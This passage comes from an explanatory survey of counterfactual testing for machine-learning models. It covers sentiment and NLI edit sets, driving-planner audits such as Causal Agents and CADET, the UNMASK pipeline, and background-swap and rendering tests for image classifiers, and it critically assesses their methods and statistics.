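Comparing the model's average response with that number can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose that adding "8/10" should raise the probability of "positive" by 40 points in the quarter of reviews that are ambiguous and leave it unchanged in the rest. The average effect should then be 10 points. A model that raises the probability by 10 points on every review would match that average, even though its response to each review is wrong.

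### Testing in both directions

A two-sided test includes both edits that should change the answer and edits that shouldn't, so a program that answers "waterbird" to every photograph can't pass. The four pizza sentences and four more about sushi illustrate which failures each kind of edit detects. The table gives the share of edits that produce the expected response from each model.

| Model | Accuracy | Swap the food: answer stays | Add or remove "not": answer changes | Reverse the adjective: answer changes |
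|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole sentence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers "positive" | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Uses only "not" | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Uses only the adjective | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Uses only the food | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Swapping the food exposes only the model that relies on the food. The model that uses only "not" also passes when the tester adds or removes that word, and fails only when the tester keeps "not" and reverses the adjective. Joshi and colleagues recommend this last test for necessary features. The tester also has to compare each new answer with the new label, because a model that always gave the opposite of the right answer would score 100% in all three columns of edits if the tester only counted changes.

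A test is also one-sided if every edit changes the label, because a model that changes its answer after any edit will score well. Gardner and colleagues advise people who edit datasets to change the label about half of the time, regardless of which words they edit. This is meant to break the correlation between words and labels, but their proof needs independence assumptions that they call unrealistic for human editing. The same balance is useful in a test, since a model that always changes its answer and a model that never does will each be right on half of the edits.

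Two existing sets of edited texts differ in how often the edits changed the correct label. In BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, the label changed 43% of the time for the median word. In the IMDb film reviews, it changed every time, so those edits alone could not catch a model that changes its answer when it shouldn't.

### Deciding which road users matter

Most readers agree on how "not" changes a sentence, but deciding which of the forty or fifty road users around a car should affect how it drives is harder. Two groups of researchers have decided this in different ways.

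In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge which road users mattered to a driver. They wanted to delete the others and see whether models that forecast a self-driving car's path over the next few seconds still gave the same forecast. Labellers watched 20-second recordings and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian "whose presence would modify or influence human driver behavior in any way". Their instructions were to mark a road user as relevant if they were unsure, because deleting one that mattered would spoil the test. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as relevant if at least one of them marked it. Even so, only 13% of road users counted as relevant on average, and 24% of those had just one vote.

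The labellers did not have to reason about chains of influence. If the car was behind a queue of five others, Roelofs and colleagues expected them to mark only the nearest one, although braking at the front of the queue could eventually force the car to brake too. If a forecasting model takes the whole queue into account, its forecast may reasonably change when the other four cars are removed, but the benchmark would count that change as a failure.

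Each model produced six candidate paths, and its error was the average distance between the car's real path and the closest candidate. Deleting all the irrelevant road users changed the error by 0.07 to 0.23 metres per scene, or 25% to 38% of the original error, depending on the model. Across models, the mean change was 0.131 metres, almost as much as the 0.145 metres from deleting the relevant ones. But there were far more irrelevant road users to delete, and when Roelofs and colleagues deleted equal numbers of each, deleting the irrelevant ones changed the error by only 0.051 metres.

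When relevant road users are deleted, the recorded path is no longer the right answer, because nobody knows how the car would have driven without them. A change in the error therefore can't show whether the model responded correctly, so Roelofs and colleagues also compared each model's forecasts before and after the deletion. The Wayformer model changed its forecasts least when irrelevant road users were deleted, so a test that deleted only irrelevant ones would have ranked it first. But it also changed its forecasts least when relevant road users were deleted, and Roelofs and colleagues concluded that it was less sensitive to deletions in general.

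Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, replace the labellers with physics. They audit planners, which take in camera images and produce the path that the car should follow. The planners they study keep an internal record of each road user they detect, so an auditor can blank out one record and measure how far the planned path moves. Driving data alone can't settle which of these effects are legitimate, since drivers in every recording might happen to brake near mailboxes. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate the relevance of each road user from its position and movement:

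ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω

Here π measures how much the road user, or its predicted motion, overlaps the corridor the car will drive through. τ rises from 0 to 1 as the time to a collision shrinks. The weight ω depends on the type of road user and can be higher for pedestrians, and c is the detector's confidence that the road user is there. In the audit, a road user counts as relevant if ρ is at least 0.6 and as irrelevant if ρ is below 0.2.

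Three scores summarise how a planner responds to an edit. In the table, a is the original plan, a′ is the plan after the edit, d is a normalised distance between plans, and Δ* is the direction the plan should move.

| Score | Edit | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Stability Index | Alter road users with ρ near 0 | 1 − average of d(a, a′) |
| Causal Response Index | Alter a relevant road user, for example by making the car in front brake | Share of cases where (a′ − a) · Δ* > 0 |
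| Causal Consistency Score | Change the style of the scene, for example from day to night | 1 − average of d(a, a′) |

Despite its name, the Causal Consistency Score measures only stability. A planner that always drove straight ahead at the same speed would get a perfect 1 for both stability and consistency, and 0 for response. The response score checks only the direction of the change, so braking very slightly for a stopped car counts as much as braking hard enough to avoid it.

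Guo and colleagues first tried the scores on 400 synthetic scenes with simple mock planners. These braked for real hazards, but Guo and colleagues had also programmed them to brake for mailboxes, and for billboards in sunny weather. The question was which objects to hide from a planner so that it would stop relying on the wrong ones. These are the results for the default planner:

| Objects hidden | Stability | Response | Share hidden |
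|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0% |
| Those with the most influence on the plan | 0.97 | 0.17 | 38% |
| All those that physics rules out | 1.00 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Influential ones with low relevance (CADET) | 0.95 | 0.69 | 13% |

Hiding the most influential objects made the planner very stable, but it also hid the real hazards, and only the response score showed this. The consistency score stayed above 0.99 throughout, so it did not distinguish the methods. Hiding everything that physics rules out did at least as well as CADET on both stability and response. Guo and colleagues call the physics-based method's perfect stability trivial because it hid two thirds of the objects. That stability is also guaranteed, because the stability test alters exactly the objects that the method has already hidden. For the same reason, CADET's high stability score is weak evidence that its relevance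 formula is right.

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive, a real planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Blanking out a relevant road user changed the plan by 0.046 on average, on a relative scale, compared with 0.005 for an irrelevant one. Blanking out the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed it by 0.048 on average. The researchers infer that the planner sometimes relies on an irrelevant road user as heavily as on a relevant one. That is possible, but they are comparing a maximum over many road users with a mean, and random variation alone would make the maximum somewhat higher. They report no response score for SparseDrive, so the audit shows that relevant road users affect its plans, but not whether the plans change in the right direction.

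The relevance formula misses some cases that a human labeller would probably catch. For example, a police officer directing traffic from the pavement is outside the corridor and not on a collision course, so ρ would be close to zero. Guo and colleagues also report that the formula sometimes misses a slow, distant vehicle that is about to cut in, and that it fails when the detector gets a position or speed wrong.

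Including the detector's confidence causes trouble even when the detector is right. Suppose a car has stopped in the lane ahead, and the detector finds it with a confidence of 0.3, perhaps because of fog. With a weight of 1, the car's ρ is 0.3, below the 0.6 at which protection begins. In a single frame, CADET scales each road user's influence so that the largest is 1, multiplies it by 1 − ρ, and flags the road user as spurious if the result exceeds 0.5. If the stopped car has the most influence on the plan, as it should, its result is 0.7, so CADET would flag it and hide it from the planner.

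## Building test sets for text

Once auditors have decided how the model should respond to an edit, they need the edited texts. A program can swap words by rule, people can rewrite each text, or a language model can do the rewriting. These methods differ greatly in price and tend to produce different kinds of errors.

### Templates and word swaps

The easiest method is to write a sentence with gaps and let a program fill them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a tool for this called CheckList. A user writes a template such as "I (negation) (verb of liking) the (thing)" and a list of words for each gap, and the program generates every combination, including "I didn't love the food". A language model can suggest more words, but someone still has to sort the positive ones from the negative ones. For the gap in "I really ___ the flight", the model suggested "enjoyed",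 "liked", "loved" and "regret".

CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple texts with known labels. An invariance test makes an edit that shouldn't change the model's output and checks that the output stays the same. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the output in a specified direction and checks that it does. Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs of the same model, so they also work on unlabelled texts.

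Ribeiro and colleagues applied all three to sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019. For example, they replaced "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet asking JetBlue to be the first airline to fly to Cuba. Such swaps changed the answer on 7% to 21% of tweets, depending on the service. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" made Google's output noticeably more positive 35% of the time. On template sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", the three services were wrong at least 98% of the time. Those services are out of date, but the tests can be rerun on any model. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

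The method's weakness is that a rule assigns the same expected result to every text, so one mistake affects them all. One published example gives "negative" as the expected label for "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." That may be only a misprint, but if the template had the same error, the test counted right answers as failures. Word swaps also ignore context, so a program that replaces film titles would set "no change" as the expected result even in the comparison with Titanic, where the title matters.

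### Paying people to reverse the label

People can take context into account when they edit text. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to rewrite IMDb film reviews so that the opposite label fit. The workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another put "deep" and "realistic" in scare quotes.

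For SNLI, workers rewrote one sentence of a pair twice, once to fit each of the two labels the pair didn't have, and left the other sentence unchanged. In a pair whose first sentence was about students in a lecture hall, they changed "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which turned an entailment into a contradiction.

The project produced 2,440 revised reviews and 9,064 revised sentence pairs, and cost $10,778. Workers took about five minutes to revise a review and about four to revise a sentence, and were paid 65 cents for each. The researchers read every revised review and rejected about 2%. Three other workers checked the label of each sentence pair.

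A linear classifier trained on 1,707 of the original reviews scored 80% on other originals but only 51% on revised reviews, which is no better than guessing. The same kind of classifier trained on revised reviews scored 91% on revised reviews and 58% on originals, so the revised reviews weren't simply harder. The first classifier had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of complaint. Workers left such words in place when they reversed the verdict, so in the revised reviews the words were associated with the wrong label. BERT's accuracy dropped much less, from 87% on originals to 82% on revised reviews.

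BERT did worse on sentence pairs. After training on all 500,000 or so SNLI pairs, it scored 90% on the original test pairs, 74% when workers had rewritten the second sentence, and 54% when they had rewritten the first. A model can often guess the label of an SNLI pair from the second sentence alone, and that shortcut fails when workers change the label by rewriting only the first. These scores are for 2019 models and aren't estimates for current ones.

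The collection has faults as a test. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers. On average, both workers changed only 25.5% of the words that either changed, and this share fell to 16% for the longest reviews. A review therefore has many possible counterfactuals, and a model's score depends partly on whose version the tester uses. Workers also tended to change several phrases in a review, so the tester can't tell from a wrong answer which of them the model missed.

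BERT could also learn to tell revised reviews from originals with 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This might be because the revisions were clumsily written, or because the edits created unusual combinations, as intended, such as a negative review that calls the film romantic.

### Contrast sets

Crowd workers may not know what a dataset is supposed to test. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers, usually the dataset's creators, edit the test items instead. These researchers listed the skills the dataset was meant to measure, then made small edits that usually changed the right answer. A small edit keeps whatever quirks made the original item easy, so a model that relies on a quirk will tend to repeat its old answer.

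One of the ten datasets tests whether a program can work out the grammar of a sentence. The editors changed "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "They demanded talks with great urgency". In the original, the last phrase describes the talks, but in the edited version it describes how they made the demand.

Formally, a contrast set for an input x is a sample of inputs x′ whose distance from x is below some limit, each with its correct label. In practice, experts judge what counts as close rather than calculating the distance. The score is contrast consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original.

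The editors wrote 5,856 items in total. Most took one to three minutes each, though the grammar items took 15. Gardner and colleagues then tested models that were among the best of early 2020. These are five of their results:

| Task | Edited items | Score on originals | Score on edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 488 | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 339 | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
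| Order of events (MATRES) | 401 | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
| Is a sentence true of two photos? (NLVR2) | 994 | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Attaching a phrase (English grammar) | 150 | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The consistency figures can't be compared across rows. A BoolQ set has almost five edited items on average and an IMDb set has one, so a model has more chances to fail on BoolQ.

Within a row, though, consistency can add information that the two accuracy scores lack. The grammar percentages correspond to 97 correct originals, 69 correct edits and 26 pairs with both correct, so the program got exactly one of the two right in 114 of the 150 pairs. The phrase had only two plausible places to attach, and the edit switched which one was correct, so the program must nearly always have given the same answer twice in those 114 pairs. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it mostly relied on whether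 a word like "demanded" or "talks" usually goes with "with", and ignored the rest of the phrase.

They also checked whether the edited items were simply harder. On four datasets, team members answered items they hadn't written, and they scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. On the dataset with the 6.8-point drop, the model's score fell by 15.1 points. People who build datasets are not typical readers, but the gap between their losses and the models' makes it unlikely that difficulty or bad labels explain most of the models' losses.

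The editors worked without looking at any model's answers, so that the items wouldn't be tailored to one model's mistakes. Even so, Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure shows that the model is wrong near a given item, but a perfect score can't show that the model is correct there, because nobody can write every close variant.

### The edits people leave out

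The missing variants are not a random selection. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example using a pair of sentences. The first describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, and the second says that the two children are eating something. To create a contradiction, an editor can change "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, a model that uses only the verbs will pass the test.

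Training on such edits does more damage than testing with them. The number stays at "two" while the label changes, so the model learns to ignore numbers. Joshi and He prove a version of this for a linear model. They split the relevant features into those that editors change and those they leave alone. The relevant features have a total strength of 1, measured as the squared length of their mean vector, and so do the spurious features. On data where the spurious features no longer predict the label, training with the edits gives a larger error than training without them if the edited features have a total strength below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.77.

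Joshi and He then sorted the SNLI edits that Kaushik and colleagues had collected:

| Type of edit | Number |
|---|---|
| Replace a short phrase | 2,760 |
| Replace a few single words | 1,568 |
| Only insert words | 1,462 |
| Only delete words | 562 |
| Change a number or quantity | 344 |
| Add or remove negation | 200 |

An average score on this collection would therefore reveal little about how well a model handles negation or quantities. To test whether the edit types differ, Joshi and He trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that learned from more text, on 700 originals and their 700 insertion edits. It scored 79% on new insertion edits but 55% on negation edits. The same model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples scored 75% on the insertion edits and 69% on the negation edits.

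The edits also strengthened the existing correlation between negation words and the contradiction label. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, models trained on the edits scored 56%, compared with 63% for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. A test set with this correlation would reward a model for answering "contradiction" whenever "not" appears.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) also reports that training on edited pairs works no better than training on a similar amount of ordinary data, but it still recommends the pairs for evaluation. This is consistent with the pizza example, because if nobody edits the numbers, a test only fails to check them, while training teaches the model to ignore them.

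### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can produce more varied edits than a tired worker. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, found that minimal edits by people or programs tended to be simplistic, and had a language model write looser versions that reversed the sentiment of a whole text. Looser rewrites are useful as training data, but in a test, the more words change, the harder it is to tell which change the tested model responded to.

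Generated edits may also fail to do what the tester asked. According to *iFlip* (2026), methods that ask a language model for a single rewrite often don't change the label reliably, and repeated rounds of feedback work better. However, *iFlip* aims to explain predictions, so it looks for edits that change the model's prediction, and its feedback includes the model's confidence. An auditor needs edits that change the correct label, whatever the model answers, because a model would almost always pass a test that kept only the edits that changed its answer.

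Many generated test sets therefore include a checking step. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) tries to reverse one verdict in reviews that judge several things, while keeping the others. An edit counts as valid if a program finds that the target verdict has changed and the rest have not. Some texts pass this check even though they describe the same thing as "poor and smooth", which leaves no clearly right answer.

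People can also disagree about whether an edit damages an argument. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) tests programs that review scientific papers, using edits that damage a paper's argument and edits that leave it intact, such as switching from American to British spelling. A harmless edit took about three minutes to generate. One researcher inspected ten edits of each harmless type and found that none changed the meaning. Annotators disagreed about 40% of the damaging edits to conclusions and 33% of the damaging edits to findings. For instance, they could not agree on whether inserting the word "significant" makes a paper unsound.

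### UNMASK, an audit from start to finish

All these methods require the auditor to know already which feature to edit. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both the search for features and the editing. Its main audit covers BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on MNLI.

They began by showing 5,000 training pairs to the language model GPT-4o in small batches, without labels, and asking for surface patterns that might predict the label. GPT-4o had to write each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. For example, "the second sentence contains a negation word" became an exact list of words to look for. This produced 625 candidates. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty rules. Removing duplicates and rules that couldn't be repaired left 172.

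The next step was to find which patterns predict a label in the data. For each pattern and label, Ravuru and Srivastava counted how often they occurred together and calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that an association at least this strong would arise by chance. With 172 patterns and three labels there were 516 tests, so a 5% threshold would produce about 26 false findings even if no pattern predicted any label. They therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted. Patterns also had to pass again on a held-out 30% of the data. The pipeline grouped patterns that occurred together and kept the ten best by a score combining odds ratio, precision and coverage.

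A quick screen then tested the patterns on real counterexamples. For example, if a model treats shared words as a sign of entailment, it should wrongly answer "entailment" more often when two sentences share many words but the correct label is something else. All ten patterns passed this screen on both models. But the screen only sorts existing examples, so other differences between them could explain the result.

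To intervene, GPT-4o rewrote pairs so that the pattern disappeared but the label stayed the same. The Python rule confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B judged the label without being told what it should be. If either check failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. For each accepted edit, Ravuru and Srivastava calculated

Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

where p is the probability that the audited model gives to the label associated with the pattern. They counted a pattern as exploited if the average of Δp was below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test, which compares each edited text with its own original, gave a p-value below 0.01.

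| Pattern | Predicts | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average Δp (points) | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Over half the words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Common words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
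| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in exactly one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
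| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The audit confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The shifts in the table must be BERT's, because RoBERTa's were under 3 points for the three patterns that only BERT relied on.

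Ravuru and Srivastava are right that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model, but the pattern they cite as evidence, in the last row, is a poor example. It has the highest odds ratio, and its average shift of −7.4 points is larger than two of the shifts that counted as exploitation on BERT. It did not count as exploitation because there were only 27 edited pairs. The researchers calculated that a test of that size had a 34% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed, so whether BERT uses the pattern remains unknown. The odds ratio is also unreliable, because the published coverage and precision imply that the pattern occurred in only about six of the 1,500 pairs set aside, five of which were contradictions.

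In two sets of film reviews used to test sentiment classification, the pipeline found word lists, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful", that strongly predicted the label. Thirteen of these lists occurred often enough to test on BERT, and none counted as exploited. The average shifts were 0.3 and 0.7 points. Ravuru and Srivastava reason that such words express what the task measures. An edit that removes "superb" but keeps the review positive has to leave or add other praise, which BERT evidently detected. The result, from a single training run, shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular lists, not that it ignores sentiment words.

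### How far to trust the shifts

When several patterns occurred in one pair, GPT-4o removed them together. In a pair about temples in Nepal, the first sentence said that both Hindu and Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form, and the second denied it "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o deleted "all" twice from the first sentence and changed the second to say that the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". This removed four of the ten patterns at once. The resulting Δp measures the effect of the whole edit but counts towards each of the four patterns, so, as Ravuru and Srivastava say, it is an upper bound on what any one pattern contributes.

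A second audit used CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Removing the patterns together suggested that both models exploited all ten patterns found. For one of these, the use of interjections, the shift on BERT was −24 points in the run reported. When GPT-4o removed only the interjections, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

The quality of the edits also affects the results. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted edits from each audit and found that 49 of the comments but only 45 of the sentence pairs had kept their label. Most of the failures were subtle, such as "never" becoming "rarely". But if a model was certain of the original label and correctly abandoned it for the one pair in ten whose label had changed, that alone would produce an average shift of −10 points, as large as many in the table. Researchers have proposed ways to correct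 for faulty edits, but UNMASK does not use one.

Both models had also trained on the original pairs but not the edited ones, so almost any rewording might have lowered their confidence. A baseline edit, such as a paraphrase that keeps the pattern, would have measured this effect. The tiny shifts on film reviews suggest that rewording is sometimes harmless, though sentence pairs may be more sensitive to it. The evidence for the word-overlap patterns is better. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT to rely less on the confirmed patterns, its accuracy rose by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a challenge set on which word overlap is misleading.

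The whole run on sentence pairs cost $9.54 in language model fees. That is a tiny fraction of what Kaushik and colleagues paid, although they got a reusable collection several times as large.

### What an executable rule can miss

Writing patterns as code lets anyone read the rule and see exactly what it tests. UNMASK describes one pattern as contradictory absolute terms in both sentences, but its code looks for "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in exactly one of them. Another pattern is supposed to find "favorite" in a negated context, but its code searches for the letters "no" anywhere in the review, so "know" and "another" count as negation.

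A rule can also miss a feature that is still there. The edited sentence about Nepal contains the negation "cannot", but the rule for negation words lists only "can't", not "cannot", so the rule treats the negation as removed. If BERT relies on negation in general, an edit like this leaves the negation in place, and the test underestimates that reliance.

Some features can't be turned into a list or a count. Ravuru and Srivastava mention topic, style and other properties that depend on meaning. A model might judge a complaint less serious when the writer sounds uneducated, and no short line of code can pick out every such text. They also ran the search on RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In one of its six parts, none of the 95 candidate patterns predicted which answer was preferred. That part may have no spurious features, or it may have only ones that the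 rules cannot express.

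## Building test sets for images

Changing only one feature is harder in a photograph than in text, where a program can delete a word and leave the rest unchanged. To replace the lake behind a duck, an editor has to find the duck's exact outline and choose a new background, and the duck will still be lit as it was in the original scene. The three main methods are pasting the object onto another background, rendering the whole scene by computer, and having a generative model redraw the photograph. Pasting and redrawing leave traces in the image, and a classifier may respond to those traces instead of the feature under test. Rendering avoids this problem, but rendered scenes may look little like the images the model will be used on.

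### Cutting and pasting

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) used pasting to measure how much image classifiers depend on backgrounds. They started from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and grouped some of its classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, fish and vehicle. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, has 450 test images per class.

ImageNet provides a rectangle around the object in many of its photographs. An algorithm called GrabCut traced the object's outline within that rectangle. To get clean backgrounds, Xiao and colleagues removed the whole rectangle and filled the hole with repeated copies of a strip from the rest of the picture. They didn't use a neural network to fill it, because a network might have learned that insects sit on flowers and painted one in. They then checked the test images by hand and discarded bad cutouts, as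 well as backgrounds that still showed an object of the same class, such as a second dog.

Pasting an object onto a new background keeps the object's pixels fixed, but the cutout may have rough edges or a thin rim of its old background, and its lighting no longer matches the scene. Any of these flaws could lower accuracy even if the classifier ignored backgrounds, so comparing pasted images with the originals would be misleading. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared two pasted sets with the same cutouts. The new background comes from another image of the same class in Mixed-Same and from an image of a random class in Mixed-Rand. Both sets have the same kinds of flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, should reflect only how well the background suits the object.

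The results for two copies of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, show why this matters:

| ResNet-50 trained on | Originals | Same-class background | Random-class background | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| Only the nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

The first copy's background gap is less than half as large as the second's, although the two look equally dependent on backgrounds if we compare only their accuracy on the originals and the random backgrounds. Between those two sets, accuracy fell by 19.9 points for the first copy and 20.7 for the second, but the first lost most of its 19.9 points even when the new background came from the right class.

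Across the ten models that Xiao and colleagues tabulated, the gap ranged from 6.0 to 22.0 points. Those models are now old, and the more accurate ones among them tended to have smaller gaps. The comparison is still sound, because when they trained a classifier on images with random backgrounds, which didn't help predict the label, its accuracy on the two pasted sets was nearly identical.

The gap probably understates the effect of an unsuitable background, though. A same-class background can still be wrong for the object, such as open sea behind a goldfish, and a random class will match the object's about one time in nine. Xiao and colleagues also searched many backgrounds for the worst one for each cutout. For 87.5% of cutouts, they found one that made the classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's. Because this figure comes from worst-case backgrounds, it is weak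 evidence about the effect of typical ones.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested how accuracy changes as backgrounds become less related to the object. They pasted objects onto 260 backgrounds to make 953,862 images, and ranked each pairing by the distance between the object's class and the class of the photograph that supplied the background. They took the distances from ten trained classifiers, treating two classes as close if the classifiers' final layers had similar weights for them. In all 35 models tested, accuracy fell as the distance grew, by between 9 and 19 points from the closest pairings to the most distant. Like Xiao and colleagues, they compared pasted images only with each other, and they warn readers not to attribute the initial drop from the original photographs to distance.

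They had placed and scaled the cutouts without regard to distance, but some cutouts are harder to recognise, and these might have ended up more often on distant backgrounds. After they adjusted for this and for size, position and background, the average decline shrank from 14.5 points to 9.9, so uneven mixtures of cutouts probably caused about a third of the original decline. On a separate sample of 30,000 images, adjusting for visible seams around the objects made almost no further difference.

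The steady decline also depends on how one measures distance. Bersch and colleagues got differently shaped curves when they measured it by word meanings or by a standard hierarchy of concepts. Accuracy rose with distance on a minority of backgrounds, which were more often scenes of human life than of nature.

### Rendering the scene

A renderer draws an image from a description that lists every object, light and camera setting. To change one of them, the tester edits its entry and renders the scene again. The rest of the description stays the same, the correct label is known, and the two descriptions are a complete record of the edit. One edit can still change the image in several ways. Moving a lamp also moves the shadows, so the tester has to decide whether to count the shadows as part of the feature being tested.

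*Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2026) used Blender, a 3D graphics program, to render simple objects of different colours, sizes and materials. The scenes varied in lighting, exposure, f-stop (which sets the size of the lens opening) and number of rendering cycles. The paper used these images to test six programs that divide a picture into its separate objects.

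They could have changed one setting at a time, but a photographer rarely does. In dim light, the options are a longer exposure, which blurs moving things, a wider opening, which leaves less of the scene in focus, or a more sensitive sensor setting, which adds noise. Drenkow and colleagues therefore drew a causal graph of how the settings influence one another, sampled combinations of settings from it, and rendered those. For each setting V, they then estimated the average causal effect on a performance score M:

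E[M | do(V = ṽ)] − E[M | do(V = v)]

Here v and ṽ are two values of the setting, and "do" again marks an intervention. A plain comparison is misleading when settings vary together, as it was when the birds on water were farther from the camera. For example, if most long exposures are taken in dim light, a classifier that is less accurate only in dim light will also score worse on long exposures. The auditor uses the causal graph to identify which variables to hold fixed, in this case the light level. Drenkow and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts the score from the setting and those variables, then averaged the predicted change over all the images.

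Two of the six programs, GNM and SPAIR, had almost the same average overlap between predicted and true object outlines, at 57.8% and 57.5%. But the estimated effect of lighting was 12.7 points for GNM and 3.1 for SPAIR, so a developer who saw only the averages would have missed this difference. A small effect alone isn't enough to recommend a program. For IODINE, no setting had an estimated effect above 2.7 points, but its overlap was only 42.9%.

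Drenkow and colleagues checked such estimates on ImageNet photographs that they had damaged digitally. They generated ten random causal graphs, each linking five kinds of damage, such as blur, noise or loss of contrast. Because they controlled the damage, they could set one kind directly and measure its true effect on a classifier's accuracy. For three classifiers, the estimates were off by less than one percentage point on average, while the true effects averaged about five points.

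### One corruption at a time

The usual robustness test adds a single kind of damage to clean images. Drenkow and colleagues ran this test too, and the results were a poor guide to images with several kinds of damage. These are the changes in ResNet-50's accuracy, in points:

| Damage | Alone | First graph | Second graph | Third graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | −10.6 | −7.0 | −4.8 | −4.7 |
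| Gaussian noise | −16.7 | not included | −5.9 | −4.1 |
| Impulse noise | −29.1 | −7.0 | −12.4 | not included |
| Shot noise | −19.0 | −3.6 | not included | −13.6 |

Each kind of damage reduced accuracy less in combination than alone, perhaps because the classifier was already failing on many of the damaged images. Shot noise was worse than blur when each was applied alone, but blur was worse in the first graph. A developer who used the single-damage test to decide what to fix first could therefore pick the wrong problem.

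A single-damage test and a graph-based audit also measure different effects. When Drenkow and colleagues set one factor, they let every factor that depends on it change too. If a camera responds to a longer exposure by lowering the sensor's sensitivity, the measured effect of exposure includes the effect of the lower sensitivity. This helps predict how a model will perform with a particular camera, but it doesn't measure reliance in the sense that a counterfactual pair does, because the pair holds everything else fixed.

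In principle the method needs no edited images, so it avoids the flaws of pasting, but it depends on the graph. When Drenkow and colleagues left up to four arrows out of a graph, the average error grew by only about 0.4 points, and adding up to four false arrows made almost no difference. But they still had a record of every factor. If the light level in the exposure example had not been recorded, no adjustment could have removed its influence. Public photo collections often lack this kind of camera data, so Drenkow and colleagues had to test their method on simulated conditions.

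### Redrawing a photograph

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a description. To edit a photograph, the tester runs this process backwards to find the noise that would have produced it, then runs the process forwards from that noise with a changed description. This preserves much of the original layout, but the model regenerates the entire picture and can also change features that were correlated with the edited one in its training images. If most blond people in those images are women, making a man's hair blond may also make his face more feminine.

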